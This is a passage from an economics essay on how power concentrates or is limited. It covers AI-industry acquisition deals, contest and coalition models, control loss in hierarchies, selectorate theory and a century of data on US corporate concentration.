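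In AI, large firms have often taken a smaller firm's staff and technology without formally buying the company. Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists several such deals. Microsoft paid $650 million in 2024 to license technology from the start-up Inflection, whose chief executive moved to Microsoft. Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and paid $2.4 billion for the assets and talent of Windsurf. Nvidia agreed a $20 billion licence with the chip designer Groq and hired some of its executives. The column describes these deals as a way around antitrust review, and reports that American regulators are investigating some of them. Such deals help the buyer more than a killer acquisition would, because they add to its capabilities as well as weakening a possible competitor.

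A leader can also partly absorb a rival. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, discusses deals in which cloud-computing companies take stakes in AI developers, which then buy the investors' cloud services. Sharma cites a 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report for the concern that such deals bind the most promising developers to the firms they might displace.

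Buying rivals can fail in the long term because it rewards people for becoming rivals. If the leader in the example pays 40 for every newcomer, more newcomers will appear, some founded only to be bought. If it buys two a year, the leader spends more on purchases than it would lose to one competitor.

The price of buying rivals matters for the same reason, and it falls in a downturn. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Mint also expects a loss of confidence to produce something like a fire sale of start-ups. A start-up that depends on investors has to sell when they stop funding it, while a large firm with profits from other businesses can wait for the price to drop.

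These are forecasts, and a bust would help the leaders only if it hurt them less than it hurt everyone else. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) notes that the cloud companies have invested billions in AI developers and data centres, so a bust would hurt them too. Some competition would also be hard to buy up. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might survive a bust and become the basis for later innovation. Still, Wheeler's mechanism is plausible, and it means a leader can gain share while its own power is falling.

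### How much an advantage is worth in a contest

Rivals decide whether to fight, back down or sell partly by asking who would win a fight. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. A common one is

x^m/(x^m + y^m)

where x and y are the resources committed by the two sides, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. The formula gives the first side's chance. If that side commits twice as much as its rival, the result depends heavily on m:

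| m | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their size. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win. Fortresses lower m, because a small garrison can hold off a large army. Winner-take-all elections have a high m, because a small lead in votes brings all of the power.

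Decisiveness, m, also affects whether a lead grows over time. If two parties commit everything they have to a series of contests, and the winner of each adds a small prize to its stock, m plays the same role as the exponent p in the balls-in-bins model. A lead then diverges only if m is above 1.

### The paradox of power

That result assumes that a party with twice the resources commits twice as much to the contest. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who helped found the theory of conflict, questioned that assumption in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). He observed that poorer or smaller sides often gain on richer ones, and argued that this happens because they are willing to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

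In the simplest version of his model, two sides each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each side's share of the pot equals its chance of winning under the formula above. Each side chooses the level of fighting effort at which one more unit would gain it as much from a larger share as it would lose from a smaller pot.

Suppose m is 1, the poor side has 100 units and the rich side has 200. In equilibrium both devote 75 units to fighting, which is three-quarters of the poor side's resources but only three-eighths of the rich side's. The poor side produces 25 units with what remains, and the rich side produces 125. Because their fighting efforts are equal, they split the total evenly and take 75 each, even though the rich side started with twice as much.

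This happens because most of the pot comes from the rich side's production. A poor side that moves a unit from production to fighting gives up little of its own output and gains a better claim on the rich side's. But it gains only relative to the rich side. It ends with 75 units of income from 100 units of resources, and the fighting uses up half of everything the two sides had.

In this version of the model, the poor side can match the rich side's effort only if the rich side has no more than 1 + 2/m times the poor side's resources. That limit is 5 when m is 0.5, 3 when m is 1, 2 when m is 2, and 1.5 when m is 4. Above the limit, the poor side puts everything into fighting and still gets less than half of the pot.

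Even then, the contest usually narrows the gap. With m at 1 and resources of 800 against 100, the rich side needs only 200 units of fighting effort to win two-thirds of the pot, so it starts eight times as rich and ends with twice the income. The gap widens, and the paradox fails altogether, only if contests are decisive enough, which in the simplest version means m above 3. With m at 4, a side with three times the resources ends with about 3.7 times the income.

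This is a serious problem for the claim that strong parties can simply beat weak ones. A value of m high enough for leads to grow when both sides commit equally may be too low once the weaker side fights harder. But the model covers only one round. A side that spends three-quarters of its resources on fighting has little left for growth, and the rich side may be able to keep some of its output out of the pot. Both would favour the rich side in the long run.

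### Why weaker parties may give up

The weak have much worse prospects in Papazyan's model of rival lineages. In each period, every player inherits a partly worn-away stock of power and decides how much to add. The cost of adding power is convex, meaning that each further unit added in the same period costs more than the last. The players then compete for a prize provided by society, and the winner consumes it. A new generation inherits the power that is left.

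A player's chance of winning the prize, H, depends on differences in power. For player i it is

H = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + e^(λx₂) + … + e^(λx_N))

where x is each player's power, N is the number of players, and λ does a similar job to m: the larger it is, the more the outcome depends on power and the less on luck. One more unit of power raises the player's chance at a rate of λH(1 − H). This is greatest when H is one half and close to zero when the player is almost sure to win or almost sure to lose. If λ is 4, the rate is 1 for a player with an even chance and only 0.08 for one with a 2 per cent chance.

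Closely matched players therefore have strong reasons to add power, and since they all do, none of them gets ahead. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In the discouragement effect, players who are far behind gain so little from more power that they stop maintaining what they have.

The outcome depends on how unequal the players are at the start. If three players begin close together, they push one another up to the model's ceiling on power and stay there as equals. If one begins far ahead, the other two let their power decay to nothing and the first becomes a dictator. If two are close together and well ahead of the third, they compete to gain power while the third drops out, leaving an oligarchy. The players can also end up equal with no power at all, if even the first unit isn't worth acquiring.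 Papazyan proves that no other arrangement is stable.

In this model, power can become concentrated without compounding. The winner consumes the prize instead of investing it, and the results hold even if existing power doesn't make further power easier to gain. The strong end up with everything because the weak are deterred from competing, without anyone having to threaten them.

The difference from Hirshleifer's result comes largely from the contest function. In the formula with m, a side that commits nothing is sure to lose to any opponent that commits something, so its first few soldiers are extremely valuable. When only differences count, a side that is far behind still has a small chance of winning, and a few more soldiers barely improve it. Which formula fits better may vary with the conflict. A guerrilla force with very few fighters can make victory much harder for a large army. A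 new car company with one small factory poses little threat to its rivals.

### Why large societies become unequal in Papazyan's model

Papazyan's main result is that equality cannot last once a society has enough players. When N players are equal, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and additional power raises that chance at a rate of λ(N − 1)/N² per unit. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 4 and the marginal cost of upkeep is 0.3. The gain per unit of power is then 1 with two players, 0.36 with ten, and 0.28 with thirteen, which is below the cost. A society of up to twelve can therefore stay equal at the ceiling, but in a larger one each player faces so many strong opponents that keeping up isn't worthwhile.

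Dictatorship survives in a society of any size, unless power is too burdensome for anyone to keep. Every powerless person has a tiny chance of winning the prize, and these chances add up, so a dictator with more subjects has to hold more power. With the same invented numbers, a dictator would hold 1.75 units of power in a society of 100 and 2.33 in a society of 1,000. Each would win about 92 per cent of the prizes. Small oligarchies also survive, but large ones fail for the same reason equality does.

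If contests become more decisive, with λ doubling to 8 in the example, equality can last in societies of up to 25, because falling slightly behind now means losing so much that everyone keeps up. But in a society that is already unequal, the same change makes the leaders pull away faster.

Papazyan's conclusion applies to "unchecked" competition, meaning only that nobody outside the game intervenes. Institutions and social norms can affect λ, but the model has no court or foreign government that steps in when one player gets too strong. He acknowledges that anyone who did step in would also need power, and so would become another player.

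The claim that inequality will not correct itself therefore holds only under some rules of the game. If the prize grows fast enough with the population, equality can survive in large societies. If players are very patient, equality at the ceiling becomes the only stable outcome, because a temporary sacrifice to build up power brings a lasting benefit. This case matters for applying the model to firms or states that plan decades ahead, though Papazyan regards it as unenlightening. His players care only about their own period, so they resemble politicians facing their last election more than they resemble those firms or states.

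It is less clear how much the result depends on the contest function. In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, an earlier version of the paper, Papazyan (2024) named convex costs and the difference-based contest as the two assumptions that drive the result. The later version claims that the results hold for other contest functions under mild conditions.

### A simpler game in which the winner takes all

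*Mean field model of a game for power* (Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues, 2018) leaves out costs and choices. Players hold shares of a fixed total, so one can gain only if another loses. In each round, every player loses a fraction of its power equal to its willingness to fight, c, times the average power of the other players. The model then scales up everyone's holdings to restore the original total. "Mean field" means that the model uses this average instead of separate fights between pairs.

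The strongest player faces the weakest average opponent, so if everyone is equally willing to fight, it loses the smallest fraction of its strength. If three players have shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and c is 1 for all of them, their average opponents hold 30, 32.5 and 37.5 per cent respectively. After one round the shares are 41.6, 35.1 and 23.2 per cent. The strongest player passes half in the fifth round and 90 per cent in the eleventh or twelfth, and eventually has everything. Karataieva and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting position without exact ties. Power can in principle remain shared, but even the slightest disturbance ends the sharing.

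A weaker player can beat a stronger one if they differ in their willingness to fight, c. In a two-player game, a player with a quarter of the power wins if its c is less than a third of its opponent's. In one of the paper's simulations, the weakest of ten players starts with under 2 per cent of the power and never fights, while the other nine fight as hard as they can, and the weakest ends up with all the power. If nobody fights, each player's share of the power stays the same.

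This advice to the weak is the opposite of Hirshleifer's, in whose model they gain by fighting harder. The two disagree because effort wins a larger share of the pot in Hirshleifer's model, while in the mean-field model a player's c only exposes it to losses and does nothing to its opponents, so staying out is always better. The mean-field model suits a bystander who profits while others exhaust themselves, but not a small country that a larger one has decided to invade.

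In both models of winner-take-all outcomes, a strong party can end up alone, either because the others wear themselves out or because they give up. Both models also treat every player as a separate competitor, leaving coalitions for later work.

### When rivals combine

The main objection to the idea that the strongest party will shut out its rivals is that weaker parties can join forces. A leader can be stronger than each rival but weaker than all of them combined. If three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the power, for example, the two weaker ones together hold 60 percent.

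With three sides, the contest formula gives each side's chance of winning as its x^m divided by the sum of x^m for all three. The table gives the chance that the party with 40 units wins, first when all three fight separately and then when the other two pool their resources.

| m | Against two separate rivals | Against the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 46% | 31% |
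| 4 | 58% | 16% |

When m is 1, the leader's chances are the same whether or not its rivals combine. Below 1, combining helps the leader, because two separate efforts count for more than one combined effort. Above 1, it hurts the leader badly, and more so as m rises. So rivals have most to gain by combining in the same contests where a lead tends to diverge. Anyone who argues that leaders will win because advantages are decisive has to explain why the others don't combine to gain a decisive advantage themselves.

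Part of the explanation is that coalitions are hard to form and run. The coalition above has 60 units against 40, so it loses its advantage if poor coordination, incompatible equipment or quarrels over command waste a third of its strength.

Each member of the coalition also wants the others to bear the cost of resisting the leader. Suppose that if one of the two partners spent an extra 10 units on resistance, each would save 8. The pair would gain 6 units overall, but the partner who spent the money would lose 2, so each waits for the other and the coalition does too little.

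The leader, meanwhile, can try to win over one of the partners with a better offer. It doesn't have to outdo the whole coalition, because gaining the party with 25 units changes the balance from 40 against 60 to 65 against 35. The weaker parties may also disagree about who threatens them. A small state could reasonably fear a middling neighbour more than a stronger power across an ocean. Historians have studied how often states overcame these obstacles, and smaller economies might face them again if they formed a trading bloc against a leader in AI.

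### The fear of being next

The hardest obstacle comes after the coalition wins, when its members can turn on one another. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), assuming that promises cannot be enforced. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. Among the survivors, any group with more than half of the remaining power can then do the same. A group is stable only if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to eliminate the other members and stable itself.

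Suppose again that three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 units of power. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate its partner. If the two weaker parties eliminated the strongest, for example, the one with 35 units would hold more than half of the remaining 60. The weakest party foresees this and refuses to join. The strongest party cannot recruit either rival against the other for the same reason, since its 40 units would outweigh its partner's 35 or 25. All three parties therefore survive.

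Members of a ruling group may thus protect colleagues they neither like nor need, because each colleague helps to restrain someone stronger. Members who fear being removed next won't help the strongest party remove its rivals one at a time. The same fear keeps them from removing the strongest party.

A small change in the shares can change the outcome. If the shares are 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker parties are a stable pair, since neither holds more than half of their combined 60, so they can safely eliminate the leader. Equal partners are therefore more dangerous to a leader than unequal ones with the same total.

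The strongest party is also not always the safest. Suppose a fourth party with 90 units joins the original three, who have 100 between them. The three can eliminate it, and because they are stable as a group, none of them has to fear what follows. If one or two of them teamed up with the newcomer instead, it would outweigh its partners and could eliminate them afterwards. Nobody should accept its offer, because no promise it makes is believable. The newcomer therefore loses everything, even though it is more than twice as strong as any other party.

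The model assumes that promises aren't binding and that parties know one another's strength exactly. Real coalitions can make betrayal harder by exchanging hostages, sharing command or agreeing on a constitution. These measures help a leader hold a ruling group together as much as they help opponents combine. The model also treats each party's power as fixed, so the three survivors can stay as they are indefinitely.

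If power is growing, the balance among the parties lasts only until one of them holds more than half of the total. From then on, that party can eliminate the rest without help, and no coalition can outweigh it. In the mean-field example, the party that began with 40 per cent passed half in five rounds. To stop it, its rivals would have had to combine before then, while the second party was still almost as strong as the leader and the third had good reason to fear them both.

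## Why large organisations lose effectiveness as they grow

A party that has beaten or bought its rivals still has to run everything it owns, and that may get harder as it grows. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* quotes the economist George Stigler's argument that if size were a great advantage, small companies would "soon lose the unequal race and disappear". Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways that size itself reduces what a party gets from its resources. Most only lower the returns exponent, k, but a lower exponent can create a ceiling once costs are included.

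### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed the limits on a firm's size to control loss, the part of a leader's intention that goes missing as orders and information pass through an organisation. A manager can direct only so many people, so a larger workforce needs more layers between the top and the shop floor, and each layer has to pass on what it heard from the one before. Williamson compared this to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on retelling. In one of Bartlett's illustrations, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

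Reports get distorted on the way up, just as orders do on the way down. When a firm adds a department, a top manager who was already fully occupied can keep track of it only by following the old ones in less detail. Control loss therefore occurs even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting aims make it worse.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model. Let α be the fraction of a manager's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out, s the number of people each manager directs, and n the number of layers, counting both the person at the top and the workers at the bottom. Then

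workers = s^(n−1)

output = (αs)^(n−1)

where one unit of output is what a worker would produce if nothing got lost on the way. Suppose α is 0.9 and s is 5. With four layers, 125 workers do the work of 91. With seven layers, 15,625 workers do the work of about 8,300, because only 53 per cent of the original intention survives six links.

Output still grows at every step. It scales as the number of workers raised to the power 1 + ln α/ln s, which is about 0.93 here. If the organisation hires in proportion to its power, and its output is what it gains each period, this exponent is also its k. The handicap is mild, since an organisation that grows tenfold gets 8.6 times the output.

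### How a mild loss becomes a ceiling

Williamson had to add the cost of staff to this model to get a best size from it, but managers' pay doesn't limit size by itself. A firm with four layers needs 31 managers for 125 workers, and one with seven layers needs 3,906 for 15,625, about one manager for every four workers in both cases. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, credit Martin Beckmann with proving in 1960 that administrative costs rise roughly in line with a firm's size, even when pay rises with rank.

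The limit comes from combining the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker earns 1, that each layer of managers earns 1.5 times as much as the layer below, and that a unit of output sells for 3 more than its materials cost. Profit is 96 with four layers, 1,075 with six and 2,595 with seven. An eighth layer multiplies revenue by 4.5 but the wage bill by 5, so profit falls to 501, and with nine layers the firm loses money.

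The best size depends enormously on α:

| Share of intention each link passes on | k | Most profitable number of layers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 4 | 125 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 7 | 15,625 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 15 | 6.1 billion |

If α is 95 per cent, the best size is larger than the world's labour force. The model does produce a ceiling, but a small error in measuring α can change whether that ceiling matters in practice.

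The growth law gives the same result. Suppose a party initially earns 10 per cent a year on its power, loses 5 per cent a year to upkeep, and has the exponent of the 90 per cent case. Each fivefold increase in size cuts its return by a tenth, first to 9 per cent, then to 8.1. Growth stops at about 40,000 times the starting size, when the return has fallen to 5 per cent and equals the loss to upkeep.

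A limit on a firm's size doesn't limit its owner's power, because the owner can use the profit from a seven-layer firm to start a second one. A ruler who wants output rather than profit may also keep adding layers well past the most profitable size, as long as the ruler can make someone else pay.

### Whether the losses have to pile up

Everything so far assumes that α is the same at every link. But a mistake affects more people when it is made at the top, so an organisation has good reason to put its most careful managers there. Goubko and Mishin cite a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which pay and effort rise towards the top, and profit keeps growing with size, though ever more slowly. For example, if the loss were 10 per cent at the lowest link and halved with each link above it, six links would pass on 82 per cent of what the leader intended, compared with 53 per cent if every link lost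 10 per cent. Even an infinitely tall hierarchy would pass on 81 per cent. Control loss would then lower output by a fixed fraction and leave the exponent close to 1.

In Goubko and Mishin's model, a firm has a best size if the cost of a manager rises more than in proportion to the size of the unit he or she controls, but may have none if the cost rises more slowly. They report that managers' pay rises with unit size with an exponent of 0.2 to 0.4, so a manager of twice as many people earns 15 to 32 per cent more. This is less than a proportional rise, which by their test is evidence against a limit on firm size.

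Calvo and Wellisz (1978) raised a different objection, that loss of control may limit the size of a firm only if employees can tell when someone is checking on them. If they can't tell, they have to work properly all the time, so the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit. This answers the part of control loss that comes from shirking, but surprise inspections don't prevent honest misunderstanding.

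Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend Williamson against these critics, and also against Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, whose 1980 model lets organisations grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. They reject that model because it implies that a copy can be more faithful than the thing copied. This objection seems hasty, because anyone who corrects an obvious misprint makes a copy closer to the author's intention than the page they worked from. Organisations make the same kind of correction when a foreman queries an order that makes no sense.

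They also argue that control loss eventually destroys every organisation, whatever its size. In their simulation, a boss gives orders and asks for information, and each message gets slightly garbled. Poor information leads her to ask worse questions, which bring back poorer information. Over 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, and the other two collapsed when the simulation ran longer. But an earlier version, in which the quality of the answer was proportional to the quality of the question, produced no collapses. They got collapses by raising the relationship to a power of 1.2, on the grounds that people distort more when they understand less. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. It also leaves out the possibility that a new boss could go to the shop floor and start again.

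The best statistical evidence comes from *Bureaucratic limits of firm size* (Canback, 2003), which analysed 784 large American manufacturers. Diseconomies of scale reduced growth and profitability, economies of scale raised them, and the way a firm was organised affected the balance. These results fit the idea that size slows growth better than the idea of a fixed limit on size. But the study compared different firms at one time, so it can't show what would happen to any one firm if it grew.

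### Knowledge that stays local

Williamson was concerned with messages that go wrong, but Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, that some knowledge never gets into a message. He meant knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, who has a skill nobody is using, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Thousands of people each hold a little of it, and it soon goes out of date. A central office relies on statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a good decision may depend on those differences. The centre therefore has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

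That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why. No one has to collect the facts or issue an order.

For a growing organisation, this mostly means a lower exponent, because it has more and more local circumstances to deal with while the attention of the people at the top stays the same. Something like a ceiling appears only at the extreme where one party owns the whole economy, and no existing firm is anywhere near that point. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that capital goods can't have genuine market prices unless private owners trade them. A sole owner would therefore have no outside prices to guide it.

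Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model Hayek's argument formally and then question its main assumption. In the model, a headquarters and two local managers each invest effort and share the proceeds according to what they contribute. Suppose a café manager owns her ovens. If she falls out with the franchise, she can still profit from what she has learned about the neighbourhood's tastes, so she puts more effort into learning. If headquarters owns the ovens, she loses that option and has less reason to learn. Owning the ovens doesn't make headquarters work harder, because they are useless without her knowledge. As long as that knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership produces more in total.

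If headquarters can record the knowledge and copy it, the advantage may disappear, and the benefits of coordination start to matter. In the model, central ownership is better whenever coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3f, where f is the fraction of that value she could achieve alone. If she could achieve half, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.5. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's central analysis of till data can already beat a local shopkeeper's knowledge of his customers, and they expect AI to take this much further. Hayek's claim that the relevant facts can never be given to a single mind now looks more like a claim about how hard it is to record and send information, which changes with technology.

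### Strength and distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a country's military strength is greatest at home and declines with distance. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram, which places two countries on an endless line and uses sloping lines to show each country's strength falling with distance. The boundary between their spheres of influence is where the sloping lines cross.

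Suppose two countries' capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart. The first country has a strength of 100 units at home and the second has 80, and each loses 10 units for every 100 kilometres from its capital. They are equally strong 600 kilometres from the first country's capital, where each has 40 units. To win at the second country's capital, the first would need more than 180 units at home, over twice its rival's strength.

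Distance limits how far a given amount of strength can reach, but the limit moves outwards as the country grows. How quickly it moves depends on how strength declines with distance. With the straight-line decline in the example, every 20 extra units of strength push the boundary out by 100 kilometres. If an army instead loses half its strength every 1,000 kilometres, the country has to double its strength at home to reach each further 1,000 kilometres. This is the same as Williamson's model, with kilometres in place of layers.

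Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, argued that strength has no simple relation to distance. Transport has generally been cheaper by water than over land, and in the cases he reviewed, the bottleneck was the ports, roads, railways and terrain near the fighting. On the border between Thailand and Laos, he reported, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. Fighting the Korean War another 2,000 miles from America would have added less than 0.3 per cent to its annual cost.

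These figures are a strong objection to measuring the gradient in miles, but a weaker one to the idea of a gradient, because some places can still be much more expensive for a country to reach than others. They also describe supply lines that no one was attacking. Wohlstetter conceded that the ability to deliver force far away does not bring political authority there, and that the new technologies were largely irrelevant to revolutionary wars.

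Economies of scale can counteract the loss of strength over distance. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* combines the two in a model of how far territory extends, and tests the model in an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when that cost was higher. A large power may therefore hold distant land uncontested because the fixed cost of challenging it is too high.

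### Falling returns to complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter extended the argument to whole societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists, rules and public works, all of which take resources to maintain. They tend to adopt the most efficient solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same resources. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left for emergencies, and some of its members would be better off leaving it. A bad harvest or an invasion that it could once have survived may then bring it down. Tainter applied this theory to the Western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest.

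Falling returns set a limit here, as they do in Williamson's firm. Suppose complexity that costs C brings benefits of 20√C. At a cost of 100, the benefits are 200, which leaves the largest possible surplus, 100. Raising the cost to 400 only doubles the benefits to 400, which leaves no surplus.

The returns on complexity are hard to measure because complexity has no agreed unit, and the benefits of an army or a canal depend on what would have happened without it. It is therefore hard to show that returns were falling before a collapse without using the collapse itself as evidence. Tainter accepted that the curve can also shift when a society finds a new source of energy or conquers a rich neighbour. Some societies have also managed to simplify. The Byzantine Empire, which Tainter discussed in later work, cut back its administration and the cost of its army after losing much of its territory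 in the seventh century, and lasted until 1453. This case suggests that the ceiling limits how much complexity a state can sustain at one time, and that reaching it need not be fatal.

### Supporters who must be paid

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a theory of government on the fact that no ruler governs alone. A leader needs the support of a winning coalition, which might be a few generals or half the voters. Its members come from the selectorate, the larger group of people who could in principle belong to it. The leader has to reward the coalition enough to stop its members from defecting to a challenger. A challenger can promise them a lot, but once in power he may replace them with others from the selectorate. If the coalition is small and the selectorate large, a defector will probably be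 replaced, so the leader can give members less and still keep them loyal.

A simplified model shows how cheaply a leader can keep his coalition loyal when it is a small share of the selectorate, the people from whom it could be drawn. Suppose a challenger offers his supporters the state's entire revenue for one year, then pays what the present leader pays but chooses his coalition from the selectorate at random. Suppose also that people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If the coalition is a tenth of the selectorate, the leader can keep it loyal with 11 per cent of revenue. If it is half, he needs 18 per cent, and if it is nine-tenths, 53 per cent.

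These results don't depend on the size of the state's revenue, so a leader hands over the same share when he is ten times as rich. Like any fixed share that a party doesn't reinvest, this lowers the constant a but not k, unless expansion makes supporters more expensive. That can easily happen in an empire, where a distant province needs a governor with his own army, who can then threaten to keep the province.

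Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the theory's statistical evidence in 2008 and argued that many of the reported effects of coalition size disappear after a proper adjustment for how democratic a country is. The theory also barely covers supporters who stay loyal out of belief or fear. Still, as long as a ruler needs other people to carry out orders, some of them can refuse, and this basic constraint doesn't depend on the statistics.

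### What a growing organisation can do about it

Organisations can respond to control loss by changing the quantities in Williamson's model. The table starts from an α of 0.9 and a span of 5, which give an exponent of 0.93.

| Reply | What changes | New exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Better communication | α rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| A second, independent reporting line | α rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
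| Wider spans | s rises from 5 to 10 | 0.95 |
| Self-governing divisions, with or without an internal market | The number of links between decision and work stays at three | 1 |

The second reporting line helps because, if each route loses one order in ten, both lose the same order only one time in a hundred. This assumes that the routes fail independently and that the recipient can tell which version is right. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between managers and their subordinates in organisations of 3 to 11 levels. All of these take up managers' time, so a higher wage bill offsets some of the gain in α.

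Wider spans remove layers but leave each manager less time per person. If managers direct 25 people instead of 5, then 15,625 workers need three links instead of six. The firm is better off only if each link passes on more than 81 per cent. In Goubko and Mishin's model, less standard work favours wider spans. Managers pass more problems to the top, so the middle layers matter less and the firm can do without some of them.

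Splitting a firm into divisions is the most powerful way to reduce this loss. Suppose the firm with 15,625 workers splits into 125 divisions of 125 people, and the head of each decides what it does. Three links now separate the decisions from the work, and total output rises from about 8,300 to about 11,400. If the firm grows by adding more divisions of the same size, output grows in proportion. But this output serves the intentions of the division heads, and if only 73 per cent of what they intend is what the owner wants, the owner gains nothing from the split.

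An internal market is meant to coordinate the divisions again without restoring the layers. The divisions buy from and sell to one another, and prices give each of them the information it needs about the others, as in Hayek's example of tin. The remaining messages are short and hard to garble, which also raises α. However, a division with only one possible supplier inside the firm may pay too much.

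Such a firm also has less reason to be a single firm. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, repeats Ronald Coase's account, in which a firm's boundary lies where organising one more transaction inside costs more than using the market. Divisions that deal with one another at market prices could do much the same work as separate companies. Their owner can collect profits from all of them and, measured in money, may compound with a k close to 1. But to direct them all to a single purpose, the owner must again give orders that pass through the layers.

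## What the histories of firms, states and office-holders show

The models so far allow k to be above or below 1, so the next place to look is the historical record. Chance alone can leave a few parties holding most of the total, so such concentration doesn't by itself show that size helped them get there.

### How luck concentrates power

The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth is random and unrelated to its size. Gibrat's law amounts to the growth law with k equal to 1 and a new random value of a for each firm in each period.

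Suppose 1,024 firms all start at size 1. In each round, half of the firms of every size double and the other half shrink by half, so average growth is 25 per cent whatever a firm's size. After ten rounds the firms look like this:

| Size | Number of firms | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 10.7% |
| 256 | 10 | 26.8% |
| 64 | 45 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 120 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 210 | 8.8% |
| 1 or less | 638 | 3.3% |

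The 11 largest firms, about 1 per cent of all firms, now hold 38 per cent of the total, although size never gave them an advantage. The largest doubled ten times in a row, as one firm in 1,024 was bound to do. Studied alone, its history would look like perfect compounding.

Concentration in this example also keeps rising. After twenty rounds in a larger population of such firms, the top 1 per cent holds about 68 per cent of the total. So even a long, steady rise in concentration doesn't prove that k is above 1. It is some evidence against a k well below 1, because large firms would then tend to grow by smaller percentages than small ones, and concentration would level off once this offset the effect of luck.

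A better test of k compares the percentage growth of large and small parties, but it is biased if it leaves out those that disappear. John Sutton's survey *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997) reports that small firms grow faster than large ones if they survive, but are also more likely to disappear. Suppose 100 small firms have one unit each, 20 fail, and the other 80 grow by 25 per cent. The group still has 100 units, so a researcher who counts only the survivors will overstate the growth of small firms and underestimate k.

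### A century of American corporations

The longest detailed record of business concentration comes from American tax returns. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used statistics for 1918 to 2018 that group corporations by size. Individual returns are confidential, so they estimated the largest firms' shares by fitting curves to the grouped data. Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1 per cent of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 to 97 per cent, and the top 0.1 per cent increased theirs from 47 to 88 per cent. Measured by sales, the share of the top 1 per cent rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

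The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, which could have exaggerated the rise in the top 1 per cent's share. Every hundred tiny new firms add one more company to the top 1 per cent but almost nothing to the total. Kwon and colleagues also measured the top 1 per cent's share of what the top 10 per cent held, and the shares of fixed numbers of firms, and found similar increases. In manufacturing, where older records exist, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from around 20 per cent in 1909 to over 50 per cent by the 1970s.

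These figures measure concentration and are of little use for estimating k. They don't identify the firms, so they don't show whether the companies at the top in 2018 were also there in 1931, or how fast any of them grew. Growth that follows Gibrat's law could produce a broadly similar rise in concentration.

The timing, however, suggests that luck was not the only cause. Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. In retail and wholesale together, the top 1 per cent held 49 per cent of assets in the 1930s, 54 per cent in the 1970s and 86 per cent in the 2010s. Purely random growth does not explain why concentration rose slowly for forty years and then faster. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Kwon and colleagues reported that the timing in each industry closely matched how heavily it invested in research and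 information technology. New technology may have raised the returns to size in one industry after another, in which case k varies over time and between industries.

The evidence from profits is less clear. The top 1 per cent of corporations earned more per dollar of sales than the rest, but the difference shows no clear trend over the century. As with the rich Norwegian investors, these corporations may have become large because they performed better.

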